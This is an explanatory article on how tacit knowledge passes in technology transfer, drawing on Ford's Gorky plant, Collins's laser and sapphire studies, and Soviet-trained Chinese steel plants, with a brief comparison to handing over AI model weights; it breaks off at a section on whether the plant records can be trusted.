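# Technical assistance and the transfer of tacit knowledge, from factories and nuclear programmes to AI model weights

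## What is handed over when a technology changes hands?

Technology transfer is the passing of the means to make or operate something from one organisation to another, such as from a manufacturer to a licensee or from a company to a foreign government. The supplier may send only things, such as machines, drawings and files, or it may also send people to train the recipient's staff, advise them or work beside them. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied what these people add, and a common answer is that they bring knowledge nobody has written down. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because a developer can hand over a finished system as a set of files, with or without engineers to help install it.

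A single agreement can transfer many different things. In 1929 the Ford Motor Company signed an agreement with the Soviet government to help build a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod, soon renamed Gorky. Ford provided detailed drawings of the buildings and equipment, and sent engineers and foremen to oversee construction and start-up, according to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry for a photograph of the plant, *Ford Motor Company's Foundry at Molotov Avtozavod, Gorky, USSR, 1935*. Robert Fraser, a retired CIA economic researcher, gave a fuller list in the agency's *Role of Foreign Technology in the Development of the Motor Vehicle Industry* (1979). The American architect Albert Kahn designed the buildings as duplicates of Ford's River Rouge plant, and a Cleveland construction firm supervised the work. Ford sold the Soviets machinery that was going out of date at home, licensed them to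 produce its vehicles, trained workers and helped start production. It also sold them 72,000 cars and trucks, some as parts for assembly in Soviet plants.

The handover therefore included equipment, drawings (usually with manuals), legal permission, training and on-site engineers. An on-site engineer is a member of the supplier's staff who works at the recipient's premises during or after the handover. The equipment, drawings and licence can be shipped or mailed, but training and on-site work require someone to travel. Technical assistance is this help given by people, whether through instruction, training, consulting or work alongside the recipient's staff, though legal definitions vary.

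### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The phrase "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. He summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) recounts that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared that states would plan scientific research and so destroy its freedom. If the knowledge science needs is too personal for a state to possess, only practising scientists can manage science. One can accept Polanyi's observation about knowledge without his politics, and later historians and sociologists have mostly used it to study how technical knowledge moves from place to place.

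*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) described tacit knowledge as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. It defined explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means", such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, by its definition, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so impersonal means alone cannot effectively store or transfer it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes both definitions in full.

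*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi from the same year, defines tacit knowledge more narrowly than the journal article, as the kind "that cannot be written down". Its example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which no parent teaches with a long list of instructions. It adds that a person with wide book knowledge of science who tries a delicate experiment from written instructions alone will fail at first, and will learn slowly if at all. If the instructions omitted a step because nobody had formulated it, that step would be tacit knowledge on the journal article's definition but not on the newspaper's, since anybody who knew it could have written it down. The wider definition is more useful for studying handovers, provided one remembers that it includes things as ordinary as a missing line in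 a manual.

Know-how, the working knowledge needed to make a technology perform, is broader still. Some of it is tacit, and some is explicit but unshared, like a troubleshooting list that the supplier's engineers keep to themselves. Codification turns know-how into documents, standards or software that others can use. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train their staff to use it. What counts as tacit therefore changes over time, though how far codification can go is disputed.

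### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

The sociologist Harry Collins began his work on tacit knowledge in the 1970s with a study of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He later decided that he and everyone else had been using the term "tacit knowledge" for three different things. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) distinguishes them by what prevents each from being made explicit.

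Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could have told but did not. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of the book, says that it is tacit "for no deep reason". The person who has the knowledge may be keeping it secret. Or they may not realise that the other person lacks it, a case Collins calls "mismatched saliences". A cook who gives a friend a recipe may leave out that the dough rests overnight, because her family has always done it that way and she no longer thinks of it as a step.

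Somatic tacit knowledge is held in bodily skill. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which riders can do without being able to describe how.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and an individual draws on it by taking part in that community's life. The rules of a language are one example. Knowing how to ride a bicycle in traffic is another, because the rider has to know what drivers and pedestrians expect of one another as well as how to balance.

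A document could in principle carry relational knowledge, at least a bit at a time. It is hard to know what to include, because the supplier does not notice what it has left out and the recipient does not know what to ask for. Collins holds that somatic knowledge can also be made explicit in principle. A complete account of the mechanics of balance might let an engineer build a machine that rides a bicycle, but a child who read it would still have to get on and practise. Collins sees no way to put collective knowledge into writing "as far as we can foresee", though he says this is not a prophecy and that some future scientific explanation of social life might change it.

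*Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer* instead divides knowledge into information, skills, judgement and wisdom. Collins's division is more useful for studying handovers because it sorts knowledge by why it was not written down, and that reason determines whether a better document could have conveyed it.

Collins says that in practice the three kinds usually occur together. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how much variation in a finished loaf is acceptable, because that depends on what the people who eat bread will accept. A car plant must involve many such judgements. The three kinds also feel alike to the recipient, because until somebody spells the knowledge out, the only way to get it is to spend time with a person who has it. Collins says that much of what his laser builders picked up from one another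 was relational, which means that someone could have written it down. So we cannot tell what kind of knowledge a visitor brought just from knowing that the recipient needed one.

### Three claims about engineers

It is easy to look at a successful plant, see the supplier's engineers in it, and conclude that they brought tacit knowledge. The conclusion rests on three claims, and each could be false even if the ones before it are true:

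1. Engineers help. The recipient does better with them than it would have done without them.
2. They help by passing on knowledge.
3. The knowledge they pass on is tacit.

The engineers very likely helped at Gorky. Fraser thought that the Soviet motor industry could not have converted to mass production without massive Western assistance, but he included in that assistance the design of the vehicles, the layout of the plant, the machinery, the production know-how and even some of the structural steel. No other plant received the same machines and drawings without the engineers, so nobody can say how much they contributed to the result.

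Engineers can also be useful without teaching anyone, by doing the work themselves, getting the right spare part from the home factory, or lending authority to instructions that local managers would otherwise ignore. That authority may have mattered at Gorky, where Soviet supervisors had strict orders to follow the American advisers' counsel or face swift removal and sometimes arrest. One sign of whether engineers have taught anything is what happens after they go home. The Gorky plant began production in January 1932. Soviet staff were mostly in control by the end of that year, and every American adviser had left by the end of 1934. Fraser saw no noticeable slowing of the industry afterwards, and Soviet vehicle output rose from 72,400 in 1934 to 211,000 in 1938. These figures are a poor measure of how much the advisers taught, because they are national, new machinery accounts for part of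 the rise, and Fraser was arguing that Soviet industry could manage on its own, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the advisers had only supplied extra labour.

Fraser's account doesn't establish whether the knowledge they left behind was tacit. An American foreman might have taught his trainees to hear when a machine tool was badly set. He might equally have spent his days explaining drawings in inches to people who worked in millimetres, which metric drawings would have made unnecessary.

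The strength of the claim that engineers pass on tacit knowledge depends on what "tacit" means. If it covers whatever nobody has written down, almost anything an engineer has to explain in person qualifies, and the claim adds little to saying that engineers pass on knowledge. If it covers only what nobody can write down, the claim is much stronger, and supporting it would take evidence that people had tried to document the knowledge and that competent recipients still could not work from the documents. What the engineers provide also affects whether a recipient will keep needing them. If they mainly supply labour, the benefit ends when they leave, and if they fill gaps in the manual, a better manual might replace them. A recipient has a lasting reason to want the people themselves only if the knowledge is somatic or collective, and even then the recipient may be able to build up the skill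 through long practice of its own.

### What the recipient brings

How much a handover has to include depends on the recipient. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave the name absorptive capacity to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows in related fields, from basics such as a shared language to the latest research. More generally, absorptive capacity is a recipient's ability to understand and use what it is given, drawing on its own skills and organisation.

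They draw partly on the psychology of individual learning. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first language, partly because the Pascal students better understood what the programming concepts meant. People learn new material more easily when they can relate it to something they already know. A firm can acquire this prior knowledge by doing its own research, by manufacturing, or by sending staff for advanced training. Since learning builds on earlier learning, a firm that neglects a field early on may find it hard to enter later.

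A firm's capacity to use outside knowledge is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because information that enters at one point has to reach the people who can use it. Many organisations rely on what Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers, staff who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. Hiring one brilliant engineer is not enough, because a gatekeeper can only translate for people who have some relevant background of their own, and it also matters that staff know who else in the organisation knows what.

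Gorky had a few people who fit this description. Fraser reports that a small number of highly skilled machinists and experienced engineers from Tsarist times worked with the Western engineers to train a much larger, mostly unskilled workforce, and that their presence made the imported methods easier to assimilate. Without them, the same drawings and American advisers would probably have achieved less. This complicates any comparison between handovers, because when a recipient succeeds with documents alone, the documents may have been unusually complete, or the recipient may have known enough to fill the gaps.

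A request for help does not show that absorptive capacity is low. In the 1960s the Soviet government turned to the Italian carmaker Fiat for a new plant on the Volga. San Román, Hernández-Barahona and colleagues (2026), in *Big business as political actors*, write that the Soviet Union, like Franco's Spain before it, lacked the technological and organisational capacity to develop mass car production by itself. Fraser thought that Soviet engineers had the competence, but that the machine-tool industry could not equip so large a plant in time. Whichever is right, a country that cannot create a technology alone may still be able to absorb it from a supplier. By Fraser's account, the Volga plant was successful enough to encourage the government to begin an even larger truck factory.

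### When the technology is an AI model

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the same model as its developer. Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called serving, or inference. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, regardless of how much its developer discloses about the training. A developer may also install a model privately on one customer's machines.

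Weights are explicit in that they are numbers in a file, which a recipient can copy without help from the people who made the original. But they are more like a machine than a manual, because reading the file would teach someone almost nothing about how to operate the model well or how its developer made it. Some of that know-how is in documents and code, which the developer may or may not publish, and some is in the heads of its staff. The know-how a recipient needs also depends on what they want to do with the model.

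To run a model, the recipient has to choose hardware with enough memory, divide the work among processors, present requests in the format the model was trained on, and notice when a wrong setting is making the answers worse without any obvious failure. Adapting a model means changing how it behaves for a particular purpose, for example by training it further on a hospital's records or connecting it to a company's software. The recipient has to judge which examples to use and test whether the change helped. Training a model from scratch requires a different level of know-how. The developer has to gather and filter the data, settle the design, keep a very large computation going for weeks, and judge from small experiments what will work at full size. An organisation can therefore be competent at running a model without knowing how to make one.

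The car industry had a similar gap. Soviet workers were building American-designed trucks at Gorky in 1932, but new models wholly of Soviet design did not appear until 1946–51. The war had stopped most design work, but it had also given Soviet engineers many foreign vehicles to study.

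## How do researchers detect knowledge that was never written down?

One way to detect tacit knowledge is to watch people try to copy something that already works elsewhere, since researchers often cannot learn what they need just by asking. If people fail using the documents alone, and succeed after spending time with somebody who has done it before, the documents probably lacked something. Harry Collins followed attempts to copy a laser in the early 1970s and a measurement on sapphire crystals in the late 1990s.

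### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. The laser needs an even electrical discharge, but at higher pressures the current tends to form an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending pulses too short for an arc to form across the laser instead of along it. Its invention, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, first worked in early 1968 and remained secret for two years. Most British physicists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first journal article came out that June.

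Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build a TEA laser reached Britain. Other sociologists were mapping communication among scientists with questionnaires and citation counts, which he thought would miss much of what mattered. He wanted to study laser building as a skill like using symbols, which a pupil can't trace to a particular teacher, even though he can say who taught him to solve equations and in which week. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. Two were government laboratories, including a defence establishment he called Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

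The laser suited Collins's purpose. It cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for equipment that any laser laboratory would have, and anybody who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Designs also differed visibly between laboratories, so he could use the hardware to check what people had told one another. It was obvious when a laser worked, because its beam could make concrete smoke, as Collins recalled to Jomisko (2013) in *Harry's Code*.

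All seven laboratories could read the same articles, but they had different personal contacts. Grimbledon was well ahead of the rest and the most willing to help, apparently because no university could threaten its standing. One university department had a former colleague there, and others made contact with Grimbledon through that department. The only Scottish department got its help from Americans who had trained in the same research group as one of its members. Otherwise the universities mostly kept apart because they saw one another as competitors. When Collins told them who else was working on the laser, they arranged no new contacts. Across Britain and North America, he counted twelve links through which laboratories had learned what they needed. Four involved somebody moving for a time, for instance as a visiting fellow or a student, and the others consisted of visits and telephone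 calls. Only one of the twelve had begun with a letter to strangers.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Respondents described two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Attempts that followed a visit to someone who had built one also often failed, and led to further visits and calls. In *Changing Order* (1985), quoted on the course page *Collins*, he added that some learners never succeeded, even when their informant had built the device and seemed to speak freely.

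Some of the missing knowledge concerned small details. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a person working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Another laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

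People could build a TEA laser without understanding it. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the more advanced version worked. Another respondent said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory recognised, only because of his earlier experience, that a successful laser elsewhere depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A visitor without that experience might have examined the same machine closely, with its owner's full cooperation, and copied everything except the inductance. One British group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when the copy failed.

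### The ringing of sapphire

In the second case, the physicists were trying to reproduce a measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly an object stops ringing after a blow. Q equals 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the rate of the small crystals in these experiments, a vibration with that Q takes nearly an hour to shrink to a little over a third of its original size. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of such material because a purer tone would leave less noise in the detector.

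Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to repeat the measurement and had all got much lower values. The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a small laser instrument to follow the vibration as it dies away. Friction in the thread, the clamp and the remaining air also drains energy, and the losses add up:

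1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (everything else)

A crystal with a true Q of 400 million, in an apparatus whose own losses correspond to a Q of 100 million, would therefore give a reading of only 80 million. Almost any mistake lowers the result, so it is hard to get a high one by accident. Some Western physicists still doubted the Moscow figures. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals grown for military use, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up.

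In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks testing it with twenty different suspensions without coming near the figure he had given them. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. After a week and some ninety hours in the laboratory, the group obtained the first high reading outside Russia, and then a similar one from sapphire grown in America. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal, with no Russian present.

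The visits changed how the Glasgow group worked. They had been hanging the crystal from steel piano wire, and Checkhov gave them fine Chinese silk thread. He used a much shorter suspension, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and absorb its energy. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. He took half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurements, so that he could fit in more runs. The thread needed a little grease where it touched the crystal. He used lard, or ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow notebooks began to record whose skin had supplied the grease. The group said that, above all, they learned patience. They would once have accepted a figure after a morning of similar readings, but Checkhov went on making tiny adjustments for days.

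Trust also mattered. Western laboratories would not have spent years on a measurement they thought was wrong. By the end of the first visits, the Glasgow group were sure that the Russian results were right, although they had not seen a single high reading. Their leader credited this confidence to watching Checkhov work at their apparatus. His changes improved the reading, and the changes he warned against made it worse. The group stayed confident through months of failure, including an episode involving the wrong crystal that might have ended the collaboration if they had been more suspicious.

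### What failed copying can show

Both studies rely on the inference that if copying fails with the documents and succeeds after contact, the contact supplied something. This loose claim is hard to deny, but a visit can supply parts, encouragement or a reason to keep trying as well as knowledge. Laboratories that get visits may also differ from those that do not.

The laser laboratories with good contacts may simply have been more capable. Nearly all of them preferred to give information to people who had something to offer in return, which would favour laboratories that were already competent. Ability wasn't the only thing that decided who got help, though, because friendship mattered too. One link existed because a physicist had been best man at a wedding. A bigger problem is that Collins found laboratories by asking each one to name others, and nobody would name a laboratory that had quietly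 built the laser from the journals. He knew this, so he also looked for isolated laboratories by sending a questionnaire to every physics department, checking grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original articles. These checks found no isolated laboratories, but they also found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven laboratories he already had. If the checks were independent, and an isolated laboratory was as easy to find as the seven, there was still about a one-in-five chance that all three would have missed it. The sapphire study is stronger on this point, because the same Glasgow group failed before the visits and succeeded after them.

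Parts are harder to rule out as an explanation. Checkhov brought a crystal and a supply of silk thread, both of which he could have posted. The crystal cannot explain the result, because American sapphire did about as well. The thread may explain some of it, because silk was much easier to use than tungsten wire, which needs careful polishing and clamping. But silk was not essential, since an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had independently reproduced the Russian results with tungsten. Parts are a less likely explanation in the case of the laser, because most of the equipment was standard and Collins describes advice and experience passing between laboratories.

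Motivation and extra attempts are harder to separate from knowledge. Collins says that the trust built up during the visits led the Glasgow group to redouble their efforts, and more time at the bench might have been enough. The Australian success came within weeks of Glasgow's, so perhaps other groups were close to the result anyway. The Glasgow group failed for three weeks between Checkhov's visits, but they were working with an inferior crystal, so this does not show that persistence was not enough. The strongest evidence against persistence alone is that Checkhov could say beforehand which changes would help and which would do harm, which someone who only offered encouragement could not have done. However, the evidence for this is the recollection of the group's leader, who by then admired him a great deal.

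The remaining possibility is that somebody left out knowledge that could have been written down. This certainly accounts for some of the laser case. The early articles were mostly claims to have got there first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about the important things. In 1974, when the interviews were recent, Collins wrote that the publications seemed to have had no significant information content. Half a century later, he told Physics Today that he remembered the information in the journals as very good. The 1974 account is probably the better guide, at least to the early articles. If it is right, the failure to build lasers from those articles is weak evidence about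 what a good document could have done.

Deliberate secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because people cannot withhold what they have not noticed. The owners of the laser with the lucky transformer did not know why it worked, and the laboratory that sent out the electrode equations did not know that banister rail would work. But once somebody noticed these things, a sentence was enough to pass them on. Some of the contact was by telephone, and whatever callers learned that way must have been put into words. The sapphire group even had some of the answers in print. Braginsky's book, published in English in 1985, recommends a fatty film such as pork fat where the thread meets the crystal, and one of its drawings shows a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the drawing as a rough diagram rather than an instruction about length.

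Collins classified what the Glasgow group had learned by why they had not learned it from documents. The length of the suspension and the quality of the vacuum were details that an author might leave out or think unimportant. The amount of grease and the care needed with the clamp had to be shown, because there is no exact vocabulary for them. He found no collective knowledge of the kind involved in following a language's rules, since both groups already shared the general culture of physics. He also proposed that authors should report how many attempts a result had taken and how many it still took, which would tell readers something about the patience Checkhov had shown. On this evidence, contact supplied knowledge that the available documents omitted or failed to convey, and much of it was relational. The two studies give little support to the stronger claim that no document could have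 conveyed it, because neither followed a laboratory that had a full written account and no contact with the source.

A footnote to the 1974 paper describes the nearest thing to such a test. A recent article on the laser had given scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, and an American university laboratory was trying to build one from it. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins wrote before the outcome was known.

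Neither study suggests that contact is the only way to gain tacit knowledge. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the advanced version of the laser, and the Australians measured sapphire in their own way. Collins noted that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise. He also warned that the laser was an unusually favourable case for his argument, because the field was so new that physicists had not learned its craft in training.

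Other sociologists have questioned how much the examples prove. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that the line between tacit and explicit is ambiguous, and that people exploit the ambiguity in labour disputes and to protect the independence of their professions. A craftsman who says that nobody could write his job down may be right, but he also has a reason to say it. Pinch (2013) asks whether some of Collins's cases support his conclusions, and sees a tension with another of Collins's ideas, the experimenters' regress: when scientists dispute a result, they cannot agree on who has repeated the experiment properly, because that depends on what the right result is. Studying failed copying, however, requires agreement on what counts as success. Collins encountered this problem in 1972, when he tried to extend the laser study to early gravitational-wave detectors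 and realised that he could not tell which laboratories had a working detector, because the physicists themselves disagreed about it.

### Other kinds of evidence

Researchers can closely observe what people pass on when one group copies another's work, but only in a few laboratories at a time, so those who study whole industries or countries use other methods. Interviews with practitioners, such as nuclear weapons designers, can bring out judgements that no document records, but people cannot report what they do not notice and may overrate how hard they would be to replace. Comparing successive national programmes can show whether countries that started later, with more published information, found the work easier, but the countries also differ in money, industry and urgency. Cost accounts measure the effort a transfer took, but they do not distinguish an hour spent explaining a subtle judgement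 from an hour spent explaining a page missing from the manual. Licence contracts show what buyers were willing to pay for, such as training or visits from the seller's engineers, but not what anybody learned. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control decide nearly at random who receives what, which makes it the best way to address the possibility that recipients did well because they were already more capable. The Soviet-built steel plants offer such an experiment, but results measured in tonnes of steel cannot show whether the instructors taught anything that a better manual would have left out.

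## Do plants that receive instructors do better than plants that receive only machines and drawings?

In the 1950s the Soviet Union set out to build heavy industry in China by copying whole Soviet factories there and sending experts to teach the Chinese how to run them. The programme was called the 156 Projects after the number first planned, although the two governments approved only 139. It cost about $80 billion in 2020 prices, or 45.7% of China's GDP in 1949, and nearly half of the investment went into steel. In July 1960, as the alliance broke down over politics and ideology, the Soviet Union suddenly recalled its experts and stopped sending equipment. (Its help to China's nuclear programme ended at about the same time.) By then some steel plants had received both machines and training, some had received only machines, and the rest had received neither.

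Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, compared these plants over the next forty years. Of the 304 steel plants, 98 had received equipment and training, 91 equipment only, and 115 neither. The equipment-only plants at first produced more than the plants with neither, but this gain faded and was no longer statistically significant after twenty years. The trained plants were producing about 20% more than the equipment-only plants within twenty years, and about 50% more after forty. How far these results can be trusted depends on how each plant came to be in its group and on whether the plants' records are reliable.

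### How the plants came to differ

Each plant was due to receive Soviet machinery and blueprints, along with experts who would stay for about three years. The experts taught Chinese engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and lectured them on organisation and planning. Production supervisors had classes in statistics, quality control and managing workers, and skilled technicians learned to operate the new machines.

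Almost everything arrived late. Soviet factories had to make much of the equipment specially and often lacked the capacity, so the Chinese started production with old domestic machinery and planned to replace it. Working beyond capacity also led to accidents. In the appendix to the working-paper version of the study, Giorcelli and Li (2021) count 48 fires, 30 floods and 37 train derailments that destroyed or damaged equipment meant for the steel plants. Rebuilding a machine took two to three years, and only one railway connected the two countries. Of 109 planned visits by Soviet experts, 95 started late, 40 because the experts were waiting for replacements for the machines they had to learn to use, 37 because their own factories needed them for urgent work, and 18 because their translators had not yet learned enough Chinese.

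Because of such accidents, three plants that had started with the same plan, at Baotou (which the article spells "Bautou"), Tangshan and Taiyuan, received different help. All three were to have a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957. Soon afterwards a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan, and the alliance ended before the factory could replace it. The furnaces were so new that the Soviet experts had to learn to operate them before they could teach anyone else. Their team reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before it could train those at Tangshan.

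Gardner Clark, an American specialist on the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited all three in the early 1960s. He found that Baotou used systematic quality control and made high-quality steel. Tangshan had equally modern equipment, but its workers copied Soviet designs "without thinking" and had to scrap an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan looked new from a distance but still ran the old domestic machinery inside.

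The episode can serve as a natural experiment because a fire in a Soviet factory has nothing to do with how promising a plant in Taiyuan is. If the Soviet Union had instead sent its instructors to the most promising plants, those plants might have done better even without them. The Chinese government also had little room to redirect the help, because each plant copied a particular Soviet one, the experts had learned particular machines, and the translators had learned the vocabulary of a particular project. After the split, a Western embargo that lasted until at least 1978 prevented the plants that had missed out from getting the same things elsewhere.

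However, somebody decided that the team would go to Baotou before Tangshan, so chance did not determine everything. If planners generally sent instructors first to the plants they thought most important, the trained plants had an advantage that did not come from chance events such as fires or floods.

### Comparing the three groups

Giorcelli and Li therefore checked whether the groups were alike before any Soviet help arrived. In the year before the planned handover, the average trained plant had 3,490 employees, the average equipment-only plant 3,600, and the average plant with neither 3,440. Each group averaged between 360 and 380 engineers per plant. The groups were also similar in the planned value of their equipment, its planned delivery date, and their distances to coal, railways and the coast. If planners had favoured certain plants, those plants would probably have had earlier delivery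 dates or more expensive machines. Giorcelli and Li also report that output in the three groups had followed the same trend over the previous five years.

The groups could still have diverged later for other reasons. The study found no sign that the government gave trained plants more raw materials, easier production targets or larger loans, or let them keep a larger share of their profits. Local party secretaries and mayors in the areas around each group of plants changed about as often and had similar education and experience. The famine of 1958–61 was no less severe in the counties with trained plants.

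To estimate the effects, the authors fitted an equation to each plant's yearly output. In slightly simplified form, it is:

log(output of plant i in year t) = α(i) + θ(t) + β(τ) × Equipment(i) + γ(τ) × Training(i) + error

The term α(i) captures anything permanent about a plant, such as its size, and θ(t) captures anything that affected all the plants in a given year, such as a national campaign. Equipment(i) is 1 if the plant received Soviet machines and 0 otherwise, and Training(i) works the same way. τ is the number of years since the plant received Soviet help, or was supposed to receive it. β(τ) measures the lead of equipment-only plants over plants with neither, and γ(τ) measures the further lead of trained plants over equipment-only ones. Because output is in logarithms, an estimate of 0.397 for γ after forty years means that trained plants produced e^0.397 ≈ 1.487 times as much as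 equipment-only plants, or 48.7% more.

A second analysis, run as a check, used only the differences in Soviet help that the recorded accidents and delays could predict. The results were nearly the same, with trained plants ahead of equipment-only plants by 18.4% after twenty years and 47.3% after forty. But a delayed visit lowered a plant's chance of receiving training by only about 18 percentage points, so the recorded delays leave much of the difference between the groups unexplained. The loss of a machine could also delay the experts who were to teach people to use it, which makes the two kinds of setback hard to separate.

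The experiment was also smaller than the number of plants suggests, because the 304 plants belonged to only 20 industrial clusters and a single team of experts might be due to visit several plants. The uncertainty calculations account for this, but 20 is a small number of clusters.

### Forty years of results

The yearly estimates in the appendix translate into the following differences in steel output:

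| Years after the handover | Equipment-only plants compared with plants that received neither | Trained plants compared with equipment-only plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.0% | +7.9% |
| 7 | +12.0% | +8.1% |
| 10 | +11.1% | +9.9% |
| 20 | +6.2% (not significant) | +19.1% |
| 30 | +1.4% (not significant) | +34.3% |
| 40 | +0.6% (not significant) | +48.7% |

Soviet machines were useful even without instructors, adding about as much to output in the first decade as the training did. Their limited working life, which Giorcelli and Li put at about twenty years in a summary for the policy site VoxEU, helps explain why this gain was later lost. A plant that wears out its good machines and cannot replace them with better ones will end up where it would have been without them. The trained plants, however, did not lose their gain in this way.

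Some of the trained plants' early lead came from using the same machines more carefully. The share of maintenance work that was preventive was about 15 percentage points higher in trained plants than in equipment-only plants five years after the handover, and about 30 points higher after twenty years. Trained plants also lost fewer hours to unexpected breakdowns and used less coke, the fuel of a blast furnace, for each ton of good metal. They employed about as many people as equipment-only plants and used about as much coke and iron in total, so most of their extra output came from higher productivity.

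Trained plants also scrapped 7.2% less output than equipment-only plants after five years and 16.3% less after twenty, and their customers returned less of it as defective. The paper treats a shift from pig iron to crude steel as another sign of quality. This is weaker evidence than scrap and returns, because pig iron is the brittle metal that comes out of a blast furnace, and a plant that makes more steel from it may just be doing more of the processing itself.

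By the late 1960s the Soviet equipment was out of date, and the trained plants were much more likely to adopt newer technology. Twenty years after the handover, they were 65 percentage points more likely than equipment-only plants to use the basic oxygen process, which removes carbon by blowing oxygen through molten iron. They were 78 points more likely to have continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs and similar shapes for rolling. The equipment-only plants were no more likely to have either than the plants that had received nothing.

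State-owned plants in the planned economy could choose to do this because they could spend some of their profits on improvements, though the central government decided on large investments. The 304 plants kept about 8 to 18 million yuan a year on average. According to the history of the steel company at Anshan, one of the largest in the programme, developing and introducing the oxygen process cost 26 million yuan and building a continuous casting furnace cost 44 million, so a plant could save for both over several years.

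When China began to open to foreign trade in 1978, trained steel plants bought less Western machinery to replace what they had than equipment-only plants did, but 20.4% more to add to it. They also exported 33.9% more steel to Western countries. A similar gap appeared outside steel. Across all 139 projects, firms that received training had 41.5% higher value added in 1985 than firms that received only equipment, and 52% higher between 1998 and 2013.

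Training also benefited plants that were never meant to receive Soviet help. Of these, 684 bought from the 304 steel plants or sold to them. Those connected to an equipment-only plant produced about 10% more than those connected to a plant that received neither equipment nor training, probably because their trading partner was doing more business. Connection to a trained plant added a further 20.3% to output and 19.2% to productivity. Part of this gain may have come from teaching, since trained plants opened schools for technicians and ran courses for engineers from related plants.

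These comparisons are all between plants inside the programme, so they cannot show whether the 156 Projects benefited the places that hosted them. Giorcelli and Li discuss separate research that compared host counties with similar counties the planners had passed over. It found that the host counties' early advantage in production had disappeared by 2010, partly because they had become too specialised. A trained plant could still outperform an untrained one in a region that was falling behind.

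### Can the plant records be trusted?

Managers in a planned economy had reason to report that they had met their targets even when they had not. The Great Leap Forward, a campaign to speed up industrialisation, began in 1958, when many plants were due to receive Soviet help.

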